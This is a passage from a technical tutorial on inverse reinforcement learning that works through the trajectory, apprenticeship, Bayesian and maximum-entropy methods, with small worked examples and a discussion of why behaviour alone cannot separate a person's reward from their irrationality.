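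The slack was larger with more samples because they add constraints, which can only make the program harder to satisfy. A small slack from a handful of samples is therefore weak evidence. Kamoutsi and colleagues treat a large slack as a sign that the program needs more features, and a zero reward gives a benchmark for what counts as large. In their test problem, a zero reward combined with a constant $u$ satisfies all the constraints with a slack of 0.25. A recovered reward whose slack is not well below 0.25 explains the expert no better than a zero reward.

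#### From a known policy to recordings

The same program can run on demonstrations. It depends on the expert's policy only through the average return $V_R^\pi$, which the observer can estimate from recorded trajectories by averaging discounted feature totals. A simulator supplies next states at the sampled pairs. The observer does not need to solve a reinforcement learning problem.

Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that the estimate is good enough with high probability if the number of trajectories is at least

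$$m \ge \frac{8K^2\theta^2 d\,\ln(8d/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of reward features, $K$ the largest value any feature takes, $\theta$ the bound on the total weight and $\epsilon$ the error the observer will accept. Each recording needs about $\ln(2/\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The number grows only slightly faster than the number of features, which is encouraging, but it quadruples when the accepted error halves and rises a hundredfold when $\gamma$ goes from 0.9 to 0.99.

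The constants make the bound impractical for deciding how much data to collect. The theorem requires $\theta$ to exceed 5 for $\gamma = 0.9$ with one state and one action variable. With nine features no larger than 1, an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound then requires about 130 million recordings of 30 steps each. In their simulations, Kamoutsi and colleagues again needed far less data than the theory requires, though many more sampled pairs than when the dynamics were known.

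### Checking the reward at fresh states

The complete test from the finite setting is impossible in a continuous space, so the observer can check a reward only at some states. The observer should draw new states for this check, because the program has already adjusted the weights to the states it used, then compute the gaps at the new states and count how many are negative.

The two-halves reward from the interval example produces no violations at fresh states. The middle feature with a weight of −1 produces a violation at every state below 0.25, or about 25 of 100 uniformly drawn states. If the program used only the state 0.9 and happened to return (1, −1), about 75 of 100 states will show a violation.

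Comparing the violations at the sampled states with those at new states helps to find the cause. If a reward satisfies the inequalities at the sampled states but not at the new ones, the sample was too small or missed a region, and adding states should help. If violations are about as common in both groups, adding states will not remove them. Probably either the features can't express what the expert wants, or the expert isn't optimal.

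If none of 300 fresh states shows a violation, the observer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of states do, weighted by the distribution that produced the test states. Violations can still occur in a narrow region that uniform sampling rarely hits, such as the edge of a cliff. The observer can draw extra test states from places where a wrong reward would do the most damage.

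When the dynamics are random, the observer estimates each gap from simulated runs, so a slightly negative estimate may be noise. Only gaps more than about two standard errors below zero are worth investigating, and repeating the simulation with more runs will resolve doubtful cases. If a real violation has size $g$ and the agent can stay in that state by repeating the better action, the expert loses up to $\gamma g/(1-\gamma)$ in total reward. In the interval example, a gap of −0.19 produces the full loss of 1.71. As in the finite case, the zero reward also passes the test, so a good share of the fresh gaps should be clearly positive.

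## An infinite state space with only demonstrations

The gaps in the known-policy settings compare the expert's action with a single deviation, after which the expert's policy resumes. To compute a gap, the observer has to know what the expert would do in the state the deviation leads to, and recordings seldom include that state. If an expert on the interval starts at 0.1 and moves right, its recordings never show what it would do at 0. The third algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* therefore compares whole policies instead, by the reward they earn from the start.

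### The algorithm step by step

A reward now counts as an answer if no policy earns more than the expert from the start state $s_0$. The reward is still a weighted sum of features, so what a policy earns is the sum of its feature expectations from $s_0$, each multiplied by its weight. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the list of these feature expectations, $\mu_E$ for the expert's list and $\alpha$ for the weights. The condition is then

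$$\alpha \cdot \mu_E \;\ge\; \alpha \cdot \mu(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

There are too many policies to list, so the algorithm collects rivals one at a time. In the version that Choi and Kim set out, with one correction explained below, it has five steps:

1. For each feature, add up its discounted values along each recording and average over the $M$ recordings:
$$\hat\mu_{E,i} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t \phi_i(s_t^m)$$
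2. Choose a random policy as the first rival, run it in a simulator from $s_0$, and estimate its feature totals in the same way.
3. Solve a linear program for the weights between −1 and 1 that maximise $\sum_j p\bigl(\alpha \cdot (\hat\mu_E - \hat\mu_j)\bigr)$, where $j$ runs over the rivals so far and $p$ doubles negative values, as in the program for a known policy.
4. Compute the best policy for the reward with these weights.
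5. If that policy earns at most $\varepsilon$ more than the expert under this reward, return the weights. Otherwise estimate the policy's totals, add it to the rivals and go back to step 3.

The linear program is tiny. With 225 features and ten rivals it has 235 variables. Nearly all the work lies in step 4.

The observer can run a rival policy in the simulator as often as it likes, but the recordings of the expert are fixed. Any error in $\hat\mu_E$ therefore remains in every round, however accurately the observer measures the rivals. Kamoutsi and colleagues also assume that the learner cannot get more data from the expert during training.

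#### When to stop

Ng and Russell let the user decide when to stop the loop. In a student report by Arthur Fischer, also titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer repeats the procedure until it finds a "satisfying" reward. Choi and Kim add a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a maximum number of rounds. Their printed test subtracts the new policy's value from the expert's and stops the loop if the result is at most $\varepsilon$. But the new policy is optimal for the current reward, so apart from sampling error the difference is never positive, and the loop would always end after one round. The expert's value must instead be subtracted from the new policy's, as in step 5.

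#### What the start state leaves out

If recordings begin in different places, Vaidyanath's artificial start state turns the comparison into an average over the starting points, so rare starts have little effect. Suppose one run in a hundred begins where the expert earns 5 less than it could under the candidate reward. The average shortfall is only 0.05, so the reward passes if the tolerance is 0.1.

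### The interval again, from recordings

In this example, the state space is the interval from 0 to 1, each action is a step of 0.25 to the left or right, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The observer has recordings of an expert that starts at 0.1 and always moves right. The table gives the feature totals of this expert and of two other policies from the same start. The shuttling policy steps from 0.1 to 0.35 and then moves back and forth between 0.35 and 0.6.

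| Policy from 0.1 | Left half | Right half | Left quarter | Middle | Right quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.9 | 8.1 | 1 | 1.71 | 7.29 |
| Always left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuttling | 5.74 | 4.26 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Suppose the observer uses one feature for each half and the first rival is "always left". The expert's totals are (1.9, 8.1) and the rival's are (10, 0), so the difference is (−8.1, 8.1). The linear program maximises $8.1(\alpha_2 - \alpha_1)$ and returns the weights (−1, 1). Under this reward, the best policy from 0.1 is to go right. It earns −1.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, the same as the expert, so the loop ends after one round.

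The known-policy program found the same weights from four sampled states. With only demonstrations, the observer needed a single recording, because neither the expert nor the world is random. Unlike the known-policy program, it also had to solve for an optimal policy.

#### Recordings that end

The feature totals are sums over an infinite future, but a recording has to end. Stopping after $H$ steps omits at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ from a feature's total if the feature never exceeds 1. For 30 steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 0.42 out of a possible 10. The expert on the interval is in the right half from its third step on, so the full 0.42 is missing from the right-half feature, whose total drops from 8.1 to 7.68.

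Cutting the expert's recordings short is harmless if the observer cuts the rival policies' runs at the same length. If it instead compares the shortened recordings with a solver's full values, the policy "always right" appears to earn 6.2 and the expert only 5.78, although they behave identically. This gap exceeds a tolerance of 0.1, so the loop would keep looking for a better reward.

The amount a recording omits depends heavily on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a recording of 30 steps omits up to 74 out of 100. Abbeel and Ng give $\log_\gamma(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ as the number of steps needed to keep the omission below $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.42$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 545 steps.

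#### Stopping too early

Now suppose the expert shuttles because it likes the middle, and the observer uses three features, one each for the left quarter, the middle and the right quarter. The expert's feature totals minus those of "always left" are (−9, 9, 0), so the solver sets the first two weights to −1 and 1. It may return any value for the third, which has no effect on the objective because neither policy visits the right quarter.

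If it returns 1, the reward is (−1, 1, 1). "Always right" is one of the best policies for this reward and earns 8, the same as the expert, so the loop ends. But the new policy settles at the right end of the interval, while the expert stays in the middle. If the true reward is 1 in the middle and 0 elsewhere, the expert earns 9 and the new policy earns 1.71.

One more round would have corrected this. With "always right" among the rivals, the differences add up to (−9, 16.29, −7.29), the program returns (−1, 1, −1), and shuttling is the best policy for that reward. The stopping test compared only how much the two policies earn under the candidate reward. Comparing their feature totals, (1, 9, 0) and (1, 1.71, 7.29), would have revealed the difference immediately.

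With only the two halves as features, the shuttling expert produces another failure. The first round again gives the weights (−1, 1) and the rival "always right", which earns 6.2 while the expert earns −1.47. In the second round the expert has to beat two rivals, one that spends more time on the left and one that spends more time on the right. No weights achieve that, and the doubled penalty outweighs any gain from preferring one half. The program therefore returns equal weights, which make every policy optimal. This result is still informative, because only a constant reward on the two halves can explain this expert.

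### The continuous grid experiment

Ng and Russell tried the trajectory algorithm on a continuous version of their 5×5 grid. Course slides on *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describe the set-up. The state is a point in the unit square, and each action moves the agent 0.2 in one direction, with noise of up to 0.1 either way in each coordinate. The true reward is 1 in the corner square where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. The corner square isn't absorbing, as Shaz-5 notes, so the agent can drift out and has to keep returning. The discount factor is 0.9.

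The candidate rewards were weighted sums of 225 Gaussian bumps, arranged in a 15-by-15 grid. The algorithm used 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps for each policy. The optimal policy for the recovered reward disagreed with the true optimal policy in 3 to 10 per cent of comparisons, but the two policies did not differ significantly in quality under the true reward.

A plausible reason is that many disagreements are between actions of nearly equal value, as on the diagonal of the 5×5 grid. Small errors in the 225 weights are enough to change which of two such actions the policy selects.

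The experiment is more informative than the plots from the 5×5 grid and the mountain car because it measures the recovered reward by what an agent trained on it would earn. It also used 5,000 recordings of 30 steps each, or 150,000 states, which a program can generate in moments but few human experts would supply. Slides from Brown University describe the original trajectory algorithm as not very practical or efficient, though an important first step, and then cover the method that Abbeel and Ng published four years later.

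### Matching the expert's feature totals

Abbeel and Ng kept the loop of guessing a reward, solving for its best policy and adding that policy to the list, but they changed the goal. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's, and it uses the rewards it produces only to find such a policy.

#### Why close totals are enough

Suppose the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights $\alpha^*$, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Suppose also that some policy $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. The difference between what the two earn under the true reward is

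$$\left|\alpha^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - \alpha^* \cdot \mu_E\right| \;\le\; \|\alpha^*\|_2 \,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The first inequality holds because the product of two lists is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The second holds because a list whose absolute values add up to at most 1 has length at most 1.

The bound holds for all permitted weights, so a policy that matches the totals does nearly as well as the expert under the true weights $\alpha^*$, even though the proof never identifies them. The expert need not be optimal. Abbeel and Ng assume only that it is trying to maximise such a reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and the guarantee is relative to the reward the expert actually obtained.

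A simpler bound is tighter for checking a result. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the loss is at most the largest difference between the policy's and the expert's totals for any single feature. On the interval, a policy with totals of (2.4, 7.6) is at a distance of 0.71 from the expert's (1.9, 8.1), but its loss is at most 0.5.

#### The max-margin version

The first version of the algorithm chooses, in each round, the reward under which the expert beats its closest rival by as much as possible:

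$$\text{maximise } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha \cdot \mu_E \ge \alpha \cdot \mu_j + t \text{ for every rival } j, \qquad \|\alpha\|_2 \le 1$$

Ng and Russell's program adds up the margins over all rivals, so a rival that the expert beats easily can dominate the sum. Here only the smallest margin counts. The limit on the length of $\alpha$ makes this a quadratic program instead of a linear one. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, does the same calculation to separate two groups of points by the widest possible gap. The two groups here are the expert's totals and the rivals' totals.

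The limit on length also determines the weight that the linear program did not. For the shuttling expert against "always left", any weight on the right quarter would use up some of the allowed length without increasing the margin, so the best weight there is zero. The resulting reward is proportional to (−1, 1, 0), and its best policy is to shuttle.

The loop ends when the largest possible $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$. For any weights of length at most 1, including the true ones, at least one policy on the list then earns at most $\varepsilon$ less than the expert. The algorithm cannot identify this policy because it depends on the true weights, so Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person inspect the policies and pick one. With $d$ features, it is enough to inspect $d+1$ well-chosen policies, however long the list is.

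The alternative to inspection is to mix the policies. At the start of each run, the agent draws one policy from the list at random and follows it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of the individual policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of drawing each policy. A second quadratic program finds the probabilities that bring this average closest to $\mu_E$, and the resulting average is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu_E$.

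#### The projection version

The second version needs no quadratic program. It keeps a single point $\bar\mu$, the totals of the best mixture so far, and sets the weights to the difference $\mu_E - \bar\mu$. The reward thus favours the features of which the mixture has too little and penalises those of which it has too much. The algorithm computes the best policy for that reward, with totals $\mu'$, draws a line from $\bar\mu$ to $\mu'$, and moves $\bar\mu$ to the point on the line nearest to the expert:

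$$\bar\mu \;\leftarrow\; \bar\mu + \frac{(\mu' - \bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E - \bar\mu)}{(\mu' - \bar\mu)\cdot(\mu' - \bar\mu)}\,(\mu' - \bar\mu)$$

It stops when the distance from $\bar\mu$ to $\mu_E$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

The shuttling expert with two halves is a good test because Ng and Russell's program found only a constant reward for it. The expert's totals are (5.74, 4.26). If we start from "always left", whose totals are (10, 0), the weights are (−4.26, 4.26) and the best policy is "always right", whose totals are (1.9, 8.1). The fraction in the formula is then 0.526, which moves $\bar\mu$ exactly to the expert's totals.

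The algorithm has succeeded after one round. Its policy goes right permanently in 53 per cent of runs and stays at the left end in the others. No single run looks like the expert's, but the mixture earns exactly what the expert earns for any reward assigned to the two halves.

#### How many rounds and recordings

The distance to the expert shrinks in every round because the expert's own behaviour is possible in the environment. The best policy for the weights $\mu_E - \bar\mu$ scores at least as well on them as the expert does, so its totals lie at least as far in the expert's direction as the expert's own. A line from $\bar\mu$ to those totals has to pass closer to $\mu_E$. With features between 0 and 1, every total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and this limits how far to the side the new point can be. If the current distance is $D$, one round multiplies it by at most

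$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{d + (1-\gamma)^2 D^2}}$$

The factor approaches 1 as $D$ becomes small, so the last part of the distance is the slowest. From this Abbeel and Ng derive a number of rounds of the order of

$$\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$$

That result takes the expert's totals as exactly known. For totals estimated from recordings, they split the permitted error in half, one part for the estimate and one for the distance that remains when the loop stops. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, then gives the number of recordings that is enough with probability $1-\delta$:

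$$m \ge \frac{2d}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

Neither formula depends on the number of states, so the method suits infinite state spaces. The discount factor enters only through $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, the error as a share of the largest possible total. If the observer accepts an error of 10 per cent of that total, the bounds are the same for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

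Both are far too high as estimates of what is actually needed. For the interval with two features, an error of 1 and 95 per cent confidence, they give about 1,750 recordings and 1,060 rounds, where one of each was enough. For 64 features and an error of 1 per cent, they give about 10 million recordings and 8.6 million rounds.

### Experiments with grids and cars

Abbeel and Ng tested both versions on the 128 by 128 grid, the case with 64 features. They gave each of the 64 blocks a reward of zero with probability 0.9 and a random positive reward otherwise, set $\gamma$ to 0.99 and started runs anywhere on the grid. They compared the versions over 30 rounds and averaged the results over 40 repetitions. When the algorithm had the expert's exact totals, the two versions converged at similar rates, with the projection version slightly faster.

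Abbeel and Ng next varied the number of recordings and compared their algorithm with three ways of copying the expert directly. One was the cell-by-cell copying described earlier. The other two learned a single rule for each block of 16 by 16 cells, either the expert's most frequent action there or its action frequencies. The block rules did better than cell-by-cell copying when recordings were scarce, because one recording gives information about a whole block. They never reached the expert's level with any amount of data, because the best action varies within a block. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert with only a few recordings, and needed even fewer if it was given the locations of the blocks with a reward in advance.

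The grid was an easy test for the algorithm because the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features, and the solver had the true transition probabilities and computed each best policy exactly. Abbeel and Ng say they were interested in how often an expert must demonstrate a task, so they did not try to learn the transitions from the recordings. The result shows that a few demonstrations can be enough when the observer knows everything else.

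#### Five styles of driving

In the second experiment, the human expert was one of the authors, who drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The highway had three lanes, and the car was faster than all the others. It could drive in any lane or off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. Each style's demonstration was a single trajectory of 1,200 steps.

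The algorithm ran for 30 rounds and solved a discretised version of the problem in each. A person then picked one of the resulting policies. For three of the styles, the table shows how the driver and the chosen policy spent their time, and the weights that produced the policy.

| Style | | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right | Driver | 0% | 20% | 60% |
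| | Policy | 0.01% | 23% | 60% |
| | Weight | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | Driver | 12% | 47% | 47% |
| | Policy | 13% | 32% | 58% |
| | Weight | 0.234 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Middle lane: ignore other cars | Driver | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| | Policy | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| | Weight | 0.009 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the algorithm reproduced every style, but their evidence is qualitative. They had no true reward to score the policies by, and they compared the policies with the same two minutes of driving that the algorithm had fitted. The comparison shows how close the algorithm came to its target, but not whether two minutes are enough to measure a driver's habits.

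The largest discrepancy is in the nasty style, where the policy spent 15 percentage points less time in the middle lane than the driver. The choice of lane may matter little to a driver trying to hit cars, and the collision rates are close. But if the driver had cared about the middle lane for its own sake, the policy would have missed much of what it was supposed to learn.

### Recovering a reward or matching performance

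According to slides from UT Austin (2021), Ng and Russell's end goal is the reward, whereas Abbeel and Ng's is the apprentice's policy. This difference matters in practice because success at one goal doesn't imply success at the other.

For the shuttling expert with two halves, the projection version reached a perfect match using only one reward, proportional to (−1, 1). That reward would send an agent to the right end to stay there, although the expert never goes to that end.

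The last reward in the loop is also suspect more generally, because the algorithm stops when hardly any reward separates the expert from the mixture of rivals. In the projection version, the weights are the remaining difference $\mu_E - \bar\mu$, which by then is close to zero, so its direction may owe more to sampling error than to the expert's goals. For the driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng reported that the weights that had generated the chosen policy generally made intuitive sense, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road in the nice style, but noted that their theory guarantees nothing about these weights. In the middle-lane style, for example, collisions had a small positive weight, even though that driver was ignoring the other cars rather than trying to hit them.

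The performance guarantee holds only in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. Suppose the shuttling expert's true weights for left quarter, middle and right quarter are (0, 1, −1), because the right end is dangerous. The max-margin version returns a reward proportional to (−1, 1, 0), and its policy matches the expert perfectly. If the middle later becomes inaccessible and the agent can only stay at the left end or jump across to the right, jumping is better under the recovered reward. Under the true reward, jumping earns −9 and staying earns 0. No recording showed the expert avoiding the right end, because shuttling in the middle was always better than going there.

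The guarantee from matching totals also holds only for rewards that the features can express. If the true reward differs from every weighted sum of the features by up to some residual, Abbeel and Ng show that the extra loss is at most proportional to that residual. Each policy's value can be off by up to the residual divided by $1-\gamma$, and the errors for the expert and the learned policy can be in opposite directions, so for $\gamma = 0.9$ the extra loss can reach 20 times the residual. The two halves can approximate a reward for being in the middle only to within 0.5, so the loss could be as large as 10. The actual loss is 8.1, since the expert earns 9 from the middle and the mixture that matched its totals earns 0.9.

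### Checking the result on held-out recordings

Without the expert's policy, the observer can no longer compute gaps at new states. It can instead use recordings that it left out of the calculation.

The most useful test compares the learned policy's feature totals with those of the held-out recordings. The observer runs the policy in the simulator from the same starting points and for the same number of steps, then takes the difference for each feature. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the policy earns less than the demonstrator by at most the largest absolute difference, apart from sampling error and what the recordings omit by ending early.

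That error is easy to estimate. A total that lies between 0 and 10 has a standard deviation of at most 5, so the average over 25 held-out recordings has a standard error of at most 1. With 2,500 recordings, the standard error is at most 0.1. A difference smaller than about two standard errors could be due to chance.

The test becomes stronger if it includes features that the algorithm never used. In the example with two halves, the mixture matches the expert's totals exactly, so comparing those two features reveals no difference. But the total time in the middle is 9 for the recordings and 0.9 for the mixture. Such a large difference shows that the expert's behaviour has a regularity the chosen features missed. If the observer suspects that the expert cares about time in the middle, the observer can add it as a feature and run the algorithm again.

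An observer who wants the reward itself can make two more comparisons under the recovered reward. First, the best policy should earn about as much as the held-out recordings. If it earns clearly more, the expert is not optimal for that reward, perhaps because the loop stopped too soon, the features are inadequate or the expert makes mistakes. Second, a random policy should earn clearly less than the recordings. This rules out a constant reward, which passes the first comparison with any data.

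Checking how often the learned policy matches the expert's recorded actions is a less reliable test, because a harmless disagreement between nearly equal actions counts as much as a disastrous one.

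## Imperfect experts and unknown dynamics

A driver commutes by one of two routes that differ only in roadside trees, of which the first route has one unit more. The driver takes the first route on 80 per cent of days. If this feature has weight $w$, the driver's average reward per trip, relative to the second route, is $0.8w$. If $w$ is positive, always taking the first route would yield $w$, so the driver falls short by $0.2w$. If $w$ is negative, always taking the second route would yield 0, so the driver falls short by $0.8|w|$. The driver is therefore optimal only if $w = 0$.

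Ng and Russell's trajectory program does a little better because it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. With "always first" and "always second" as the comparison policies, it returns the largest weight allowed, so the data determine the weight's sign, but its size comes only from the bound.

Suppose instead that the probability of taking a route grows exponentially with its reward:

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{e^{w}}{e^{w} + 1} = 0.8$$

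This gives $e^w = 4$, so $w = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. The occasional trips by the second route, which previously ruled out every non-zero weight, now determine the weight's size. A driver who took the first route on 90 per cent of days would have a weight of 2.20.

### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built such choices into a statistical model. The likelihood of a recorded action is

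$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a')}}$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards under the reward $R$. The confidence parameter $\alpha$ expresses how reliably the expert picks good actions. At $\alpha = 0$ the expert acts at random and the recordings carry no information about the reward. As $\alpha$ grows, the model approaches a perfect expert. Multiplying the likelihoods of all recorded actions by a prior, the probability of each reward before any data, gives the posterior up to a constant.

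If $\alpha = 1$, the prior on $w$ is flat, and the driver takes the first route on eight of ten trips, the posterior for $w$ has a mean of 1.59 and a standard deviation of 0.88. The posterior probability that the driver dislikes trees is 2 per cent. If the driver takes the first route on 80 of 100 trips, the mean is 1.41 and the standard deviation is 0.25.

The prior matters most when data are scarce. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero, for problems where most states have negligible rewards. With this prior at scale 1, the most probable weight is 0.85 instead of 1.39 after ten trips, and 1.32 after 100. Ramachandran and Amir also state that Ng and Russell's finite program returns the most probable reward under such a prior when the policy is optimal and fully known, so the program's penalty on large rewards acts as a prior belief that rewards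 are sparse.

The denominator of the likelihood depends on the reward, so the observer has to recompute it for each candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir's convergence proof treats it as constant. If eight of ten trips take the first route, treating the denominator as constant would make the likelihood proportional to $e^{8\alpha w}$ for positive weights. The likelihood would then grow without limit as $w$ increases, and the two trips by the second route would have no effect on it.

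The posterior has no simple formula in larger problems, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It takes a random walk over reward tables and accepts or rejects each step by comparing posterior probabilities. It solves the MDP again only when the current policy stops being optimal. They tested it on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect experts, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The recovered rewards were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value.

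### Maximum-entropy IRL

Matching an expert's feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng do, leaves open which of many matching behaviours to choose. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over paths with the highest entropy, because it adds no preference beyond those the totals require. In a world without random transitions, a path $\zeta$ with feature totals $f_\zeta$ then has probability

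$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the numerators over all paths. The weights $\theta$ are the multipliers that enforce the match, and Gleave and Toyer explain that they can also serve as reward weights.

The same weights maximise the likelihood of the recorded paths. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the recorded feature totals $\tilde f$ minus the totals the model predicts:

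$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta$$

For the driver, the gradient is 0.8 minus the predicted share of trips by the first route. At $w = 0$ the prediction is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.3. With a step size of 4, the weight moves to 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.37, and settles at 1.39.

Listing every path is impossible in a large network, so each round of fitting works through the states:

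1. Start from the end of the horizon and work backwards, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all continuations from each state.
2. Divide each action's sum by the total for its state, which gives the action probabilities.
3. Start from the initial state and work forwards with these probabilities to find the expected number of visits to each state.
4. Multiply the visits by the features, subtract the result from the recorded totals and adjust the weights.

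When transitions are deterministic, the problem is convex, so gradient steps lead to the best weights. At those weights, the policy's expected feature totals match those of the demonstrations, which gives Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee with one randomised policy instead of a mixture of policies.

#### The correction for random dynamics

When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues approximate a path's probability by multiplying its exponentiated reward by the probability of its random outcomes. Suppose a safe action yields 0 and a gamble yields 2 or −2 with equal chance. The gamble scores $(e^2 + e^{-2})/2 = 3.76$ and the safe action scores 1, so the model predicts that the expert gambles 79 per cent of the time. Both actions yield 0 on average, but the model counts the lucky outcome as if the expert had chosen it.

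Gleave and Toyer describe a related bias in the entropy. The entropy of a path is the entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy of the world's transitions, so maximising the sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Maximum causal entropy IRL counts only the entropy of the choices, each conditioned on what the agent knows at that moment, and predicts that the expert gambles half the time. When transitions are deterministic, the two versions give the same answer.

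### The answer depends on the assumed kind of error

Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL agree when there are two routes but can disagree when there are three. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, one road leads directly from A to B, while another forks into two on the way. If all three paths are equally good, the maximum-entropy model gives each a probability of one third. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood compares actions at each junction, so it gives the direct road a probability of one half and the other two paths one quarter each. If a driver takes each path a third of the time, maximum-entropy IRL infers equal rewards, while Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood with $\alpha = 1$ gives the direct road a reward that is lower by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

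Even with two routes, the 80 per cent supports very different conclusions:

| Assumed behaviour of the driver | Implied weight of trees |
|---|---|
| Exponential choice with $\alpha = 1$ | 1.39 |
| Exponential choice with $\alpha = 2$ | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin on 40% of days, otherwise takes the better route | Any positive number |
| Exponential choice with $\alpha = 1$, plus a habit that favours the first route by 2 units | −0.61 |

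All of these assumptions fit the recordings exactly, so recording more days of driving would not show which one is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that the maximum-entropy model can explain any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Unless the observer restricts the form of the reward, a perfect fit is no evidence that the expert makes the assumed kind of errors.

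Some methods fix the confidence parameter, and others estimate it together with the reward. For the driver, the data determine only the product $\alpha w$. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives demonstrators a separate confidence value for each feature, because people may attend to some features and neglect others. It uses one set of values for the initial demonstrations and another for those recorded after the robot has directed the person's attention to neglected features, but assumes the same reward for both.

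Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how wrong the model of the expert can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They cover experts modelled as optimal, as exponential choosers or as maximisers of causal entropy. A sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), characterises the departures from the model that keep the error in the reward below a chosen threshold. Checking such conditions for a real person requires some independent knowledge of how that person errs.

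#### Mistakes or hidden reasons

Economists use the same exponential formula but interpret it differently. In dynamic discrete choice models, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, the person always chooses optimally but knows things the observer doesn't. For example, the driver might have an errand on the second route one day in five. If the effects of these unseen reasons on the value of each choice follow a bell-shaped distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities match the exponential formula exactly.

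The recovered weight is 1.39 under both interpretations, but the difference between them matters when a navigation system takes over choosing the route. If the trips by the second route are mistakes, always choosing the first route raises the driver's average reward from 1.11 to 1.39. If the driver has hidden reasons for those trips, the same policy lowers the driver's average reward by 0.22 per trip because it ignores those reasons.

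### Can behaviour separate reward from irrationality?

The driver with the 80 per cent habit might want to take the first route and usually succeed, or want to take the second and usually fail. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never settle which of such explanations is right. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Even an observer who knows the complete policy has to work out both the reward and the planner.

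For any policy and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. The observed policy therefore rules out no reward. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can account for any behaviour there too. Whatever policy an assistant then follows, its loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward consistent with the observations. If each route's reward can be anything from −1 to 1, the largest loss is 2, and even an assistant that tosses a coin can lose 1 on average.

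The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the policy also generates it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to this limit:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does
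- a planner that seeks the smallest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of someone's goals and biases is longer because it contains more information than the policy. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so an account in which a person competently pursues a goal is hardly shorter than one in which they want the opposite and consistently fail. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because program length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

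Their own answer is that the observer must add "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply. People often agree on who is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share such assumptions. Some researchers supply them by specifying a bias, such as short-sighted planning or excessive discounting of the future, and inferring its strength together with the preferences. Others learn how people plan, either by assuming that people are nearly rational or by using examples in which the reward is known. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on learning from human feedback, cites results in which modelling structured irrationality improved the inferred rewards, and others in which adding known biases improved methods that learn people's decision procedures.

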